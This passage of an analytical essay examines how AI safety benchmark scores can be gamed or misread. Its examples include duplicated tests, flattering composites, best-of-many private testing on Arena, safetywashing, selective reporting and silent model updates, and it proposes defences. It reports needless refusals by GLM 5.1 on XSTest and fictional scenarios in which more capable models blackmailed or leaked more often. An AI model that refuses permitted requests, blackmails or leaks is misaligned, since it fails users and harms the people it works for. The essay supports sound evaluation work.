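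Clone-proof rules in this sense don't protect against duplicated tests, because tests act as voters and most voting rules are supposed to respond to an extra voter, even one who agrees with another. GPT-5.5 and Opus tie 3–3 under pairwise majority, so duplicating any one test would decide the winner. Exact copies don't change the result under a ceiling on every test, a worst-case rule or a Pareto filter. Under a worst-case rule, an added test can only worsen a model's worst score or leave it unchanged, so a developer can't improve that score by adding tests.

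Evaluators who want to keep using an average can remove near-duplicate benchmarks. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a new model, describes how the model's developers cut 44 candidate benchmarks to 23. Within each subject area, they treated benchmarks as near-duplicates if their rankings of models correlated above 0.6, and kept one from each group of near-duplicates.

Using only a correlation cut-off to discard safety tests would be risky, since correlated tests may measure different harms. On the CAIS table, virology and miscalibration have a rank correlation of 0.83, so the cut-off would discard one of them. It seems better to group tests by the harm they measure, fix each group's weight, and let new tests share the weight of their group.

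### Flattering composites and needless refusals

If several composites exist, a company may not need to alter any of them, because it can cite the one that ranks it highest. Alibaba, Z.ai and Anthropic can each truthfully claim first place on at least one of the four composites on the Future of Life Institute's sheets. If eight equally safe models took four unrelated tests, each model would have a 41% chance of topping at least one by luck.

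Some composites also reward behaviour that is easy to produce but not very useful. GLM 5.1 leads AIR-Bench, which rewards refusal, but scores only 0.46 on XSTest, which penalises needless refusals. A model that refused every XSTest prompt would get 44% right.

Needless refusal can't fully explain GLM's scores, though. GLM scored 0.81 on SimpleSafetyTests, the lowest in the HELM table, and a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. GLM seems to refuse in the wrong places, which a composite that counts only refusals can't show.

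Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give a cleaner demonstration. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and say whether each is safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its score is

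$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690$$

A program that gives every record the same label beats five of the 21 real models tested, all of which at least assessed whether each record was safe. OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 0.702, even though it correctly cleared 97% of the safe records. A simple fix is to average a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe ones. The program then scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

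Incompetence can also look like safety. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score, but it correctly identified only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safety from inability in eight AI agents that operate phones. General ability correlated at 0.906 with whether an agent produced a relevant action at all, but at only 0.239 with whether its choices were safe.

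### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler problem, in which developers present improvements in general ability as progress on safety. The paper combines each model's results on a dozen ability tests into one score, then measures how closely results on various safety benchmarks correlate with it. If the correlation is strong, a developer could probably raise its score on that safety benchmark just by training a bigger model.

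| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Whether replies suit human preferences | 79% |
| ANLI | Resistance to misleading text | 82% |
| Brier score on MMLU | Calibration | 96% |
| RMS calibration error on MMLU | Calibration | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to jailbreaks | −31% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −88% |

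A model's calibration result can depend heavily on whether it is measured by Brier score or RMS calibration error. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. It is the sum of calibration error and a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right 95% of the time and always says it is 95% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have an RMS calibration error of zero. But under the version of the Brier formula for a right-or-wrong answer, the first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.05.

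Given these correlations, a larger model would tend to improve on the first three benchmarks in the table and get worse on the last. In an average, the gains could outweigh the loss, so the model's composite score could rise even as it learned more about dangerous pathogens.

A safety test that correlates with ability can still be useful. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and a hospital would benefit from that whatever the cause. They object to a developer claiming credit for safety work it didn't do, and to research money going to problems that bigger models would solve anyway.

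Their models are now old, and later results are less consistent. Wang and colleagues found that the link depended on the measure even within one benchmark. Across 20 models released in 2024 and 2025, MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with R-Judge's F1 but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model judged safe. They also tested whether models would avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40.

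Correlations across a small group of models can easily be misleading. Wang and colleagues found a strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared across 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had correlations of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. The CAIS table also has only seven models, so the same caution applies to it.

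### Picking the best of many attempts

The best-documented case of gaming involves Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model there privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and Google had 10 private models there in the first three months of 2025. The votes measure what people like rather than safety, but the same method would work on any noisy test.

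Picking the best of several noisy scores gives a biased result even if the versions tested are identical. Suppose a model's true misbehavior rate is 10%, and a developer runs a 100-prompt safety test on 27 copies of it. The lowest of the 27 measured rates will average about 4.5%, so the developer could report less than half the true rate without altering any results.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. The size of the advantage is less clear from the paper's simulations, since the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

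LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also said that any company could submit as many versions as it liked, as long as Arena had the capacity. The first point is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company exploits noise when it keeps only its best score. Many of the researchers who made the criticism worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though they disclosed this.

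Training on data from a test can raise a model's score as much as repeated attempts can. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

A developer can also enter different models for different tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" in this way. A composite of those scores would not describe any single model that people could use.

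Arena (2026) now requires a company to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one it will release. If the model isn't public within two weeks of its score, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. These rules address the use of special versions but do less about luck, since a company could still release whichever version happened to score best.

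*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), however, found no statistically significant sign that developers had optimised for particular benchmarks or reported scores strategically. It compared estimates of models' ability from nine benchmarks that developers were thought to optimise for with estimates from ten others. The effect could have been too small to detect, and the benchmarks measured ability rather than safety, but the result is a reason to doubt that gaming explains most of the differences between leading models.

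### What developers report about themselves

Selective reporting is harder to prove because nobody outside a company knows which tests it ran, but researchers can still study what it publishes. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. It scored each from 0 to 3 for detail on seven topics such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers averaged 0.77 and independent evaluators 2.64.

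Part of that gap is unsurprising, since an independent paper about bias will say more about bias than a general launch document. The decline over time is more suggestive of selective reporting. Developers used to report environmental impacts fairly often, which shows that they could, but did so much less after late 2023. One industry interviewee said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad", so they report nothing. Others described a lack of good methods and staff, so protecting their image isn't the only reason developers leave things out. The study didn't cover dangers such as biological weapons.

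Documentation for open-weight models is also uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. About three-quarters had some safety information, but it was often just a warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of any test. How much a developer wrote was almost unrelated to the model's popularity.

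A company could publish excellent safety scores for one version of a model and then replace it with a less safe version under the same name. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine large AI providers publish quantitative safety results and six compare successive versions, but it found no public mechanism that ties those results to the model customers use. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" name, for example, referred to a series of different systems over 19 months.

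Readers can rarely check a score against a second source. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Different settings could explain many of these differences, but a developer can also choose the settings that suit its model.

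*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks. One thought that companies often develop and publicise such benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Those who worked in industry said that their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five people are too few to generalise from, but if the pattern is common, companies may be advertising one set of results and basing decisions on another.

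### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to fix the tests, the weights and the treatment of missing scores before anyone sees the results. This stops a developer, or an evaluator who favours one, from trying all 63 selections and choosing the one that gives the result they want. For leaderboards, Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those for private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

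With a fixed rule, an evaluator can't easily respond to a broken test, such as Gemini's apparent zero for social bias, or to a new kind of harm. Developers also know exactly which tests are worth training on. The evaluator can deal with the first problem by allowing changes for a published reason and giving the verdict under both the old and the new rule. Limits on private testing also have a drawback, because developers need to try out versions of a model to find faults. They could do that on separate practice tests that don't count towards the verdict.

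Hidden tests deal with the second problem. For example, AI developers know which hazards AILuminate covers, but its prompts are secret. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the prompts or in how the evaluators marked the answers. An independent auditor could check both in confidence, and the evaluators could publish a sample.

Test prompts also stop being secret once an evaluator uses them on a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company receives every prompt. Singh and colleagues note that companies that connect to Arena in this way can collect all the prompts their models receive there. A contract can forbid a company to train on them, but a breach would be hard to detect. Evaluators can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running them on their own machines. For other models, they have to keep writing new prompts, which is expensive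 and makes scores from different years harder to compare.

A developer who can submit repeatedly to a hidden test and see each score can learn something about the test. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it is clearly better than the developer's previous best. This prevents developers from slowly raising their scores by trial and error, but it also hides small real improvements.

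Fixed rules and hidden prompts don't prevent a company from quoting whichever composite score makes it look safest. Outside evaluators can help because they can choose the tests, run them on the released model and publish the results whether or not the company likes them. To do this, they need access and independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers have only narrow rights to redact, and that evaluators control the text and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. It cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared private information without requiring their approval of what METR published.

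The drawback is that companies can refuse to take part. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that stricter disclosure demands may make them less willing to volunteer. An evaluator who depends on being invited may also hesitate to publish something that would prevent another invitation. A legal requirement to accept evaluators would remove much of this pressure, but who chose and paid the evaluators would then matter a great deal.

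Of these defences, publishing the full table of scores probably gives the most protection for the effort. It would let a rival, a journalist or a buyer discover within minutes that a developer's claim to be safest depends on leaving out virology. Publishing the table takes little work when the results already exist, and it doesn't require revealing the prompts. Most buyers won't read the table, but they can benefit from the few people who do.

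A table only helps if it is complete and readers know how the evaluators produced it. The median benchmark in *EVALUATION CARDS* had documentation for about 11% of the recommended items, and filling in every item by hand would be a lot of work for developers. A short list would be enough to detect most of the methods described here: every test the developer ran, the number of versions it tried, the settings, the refusal rate on harmless prompts, and the exact model version.
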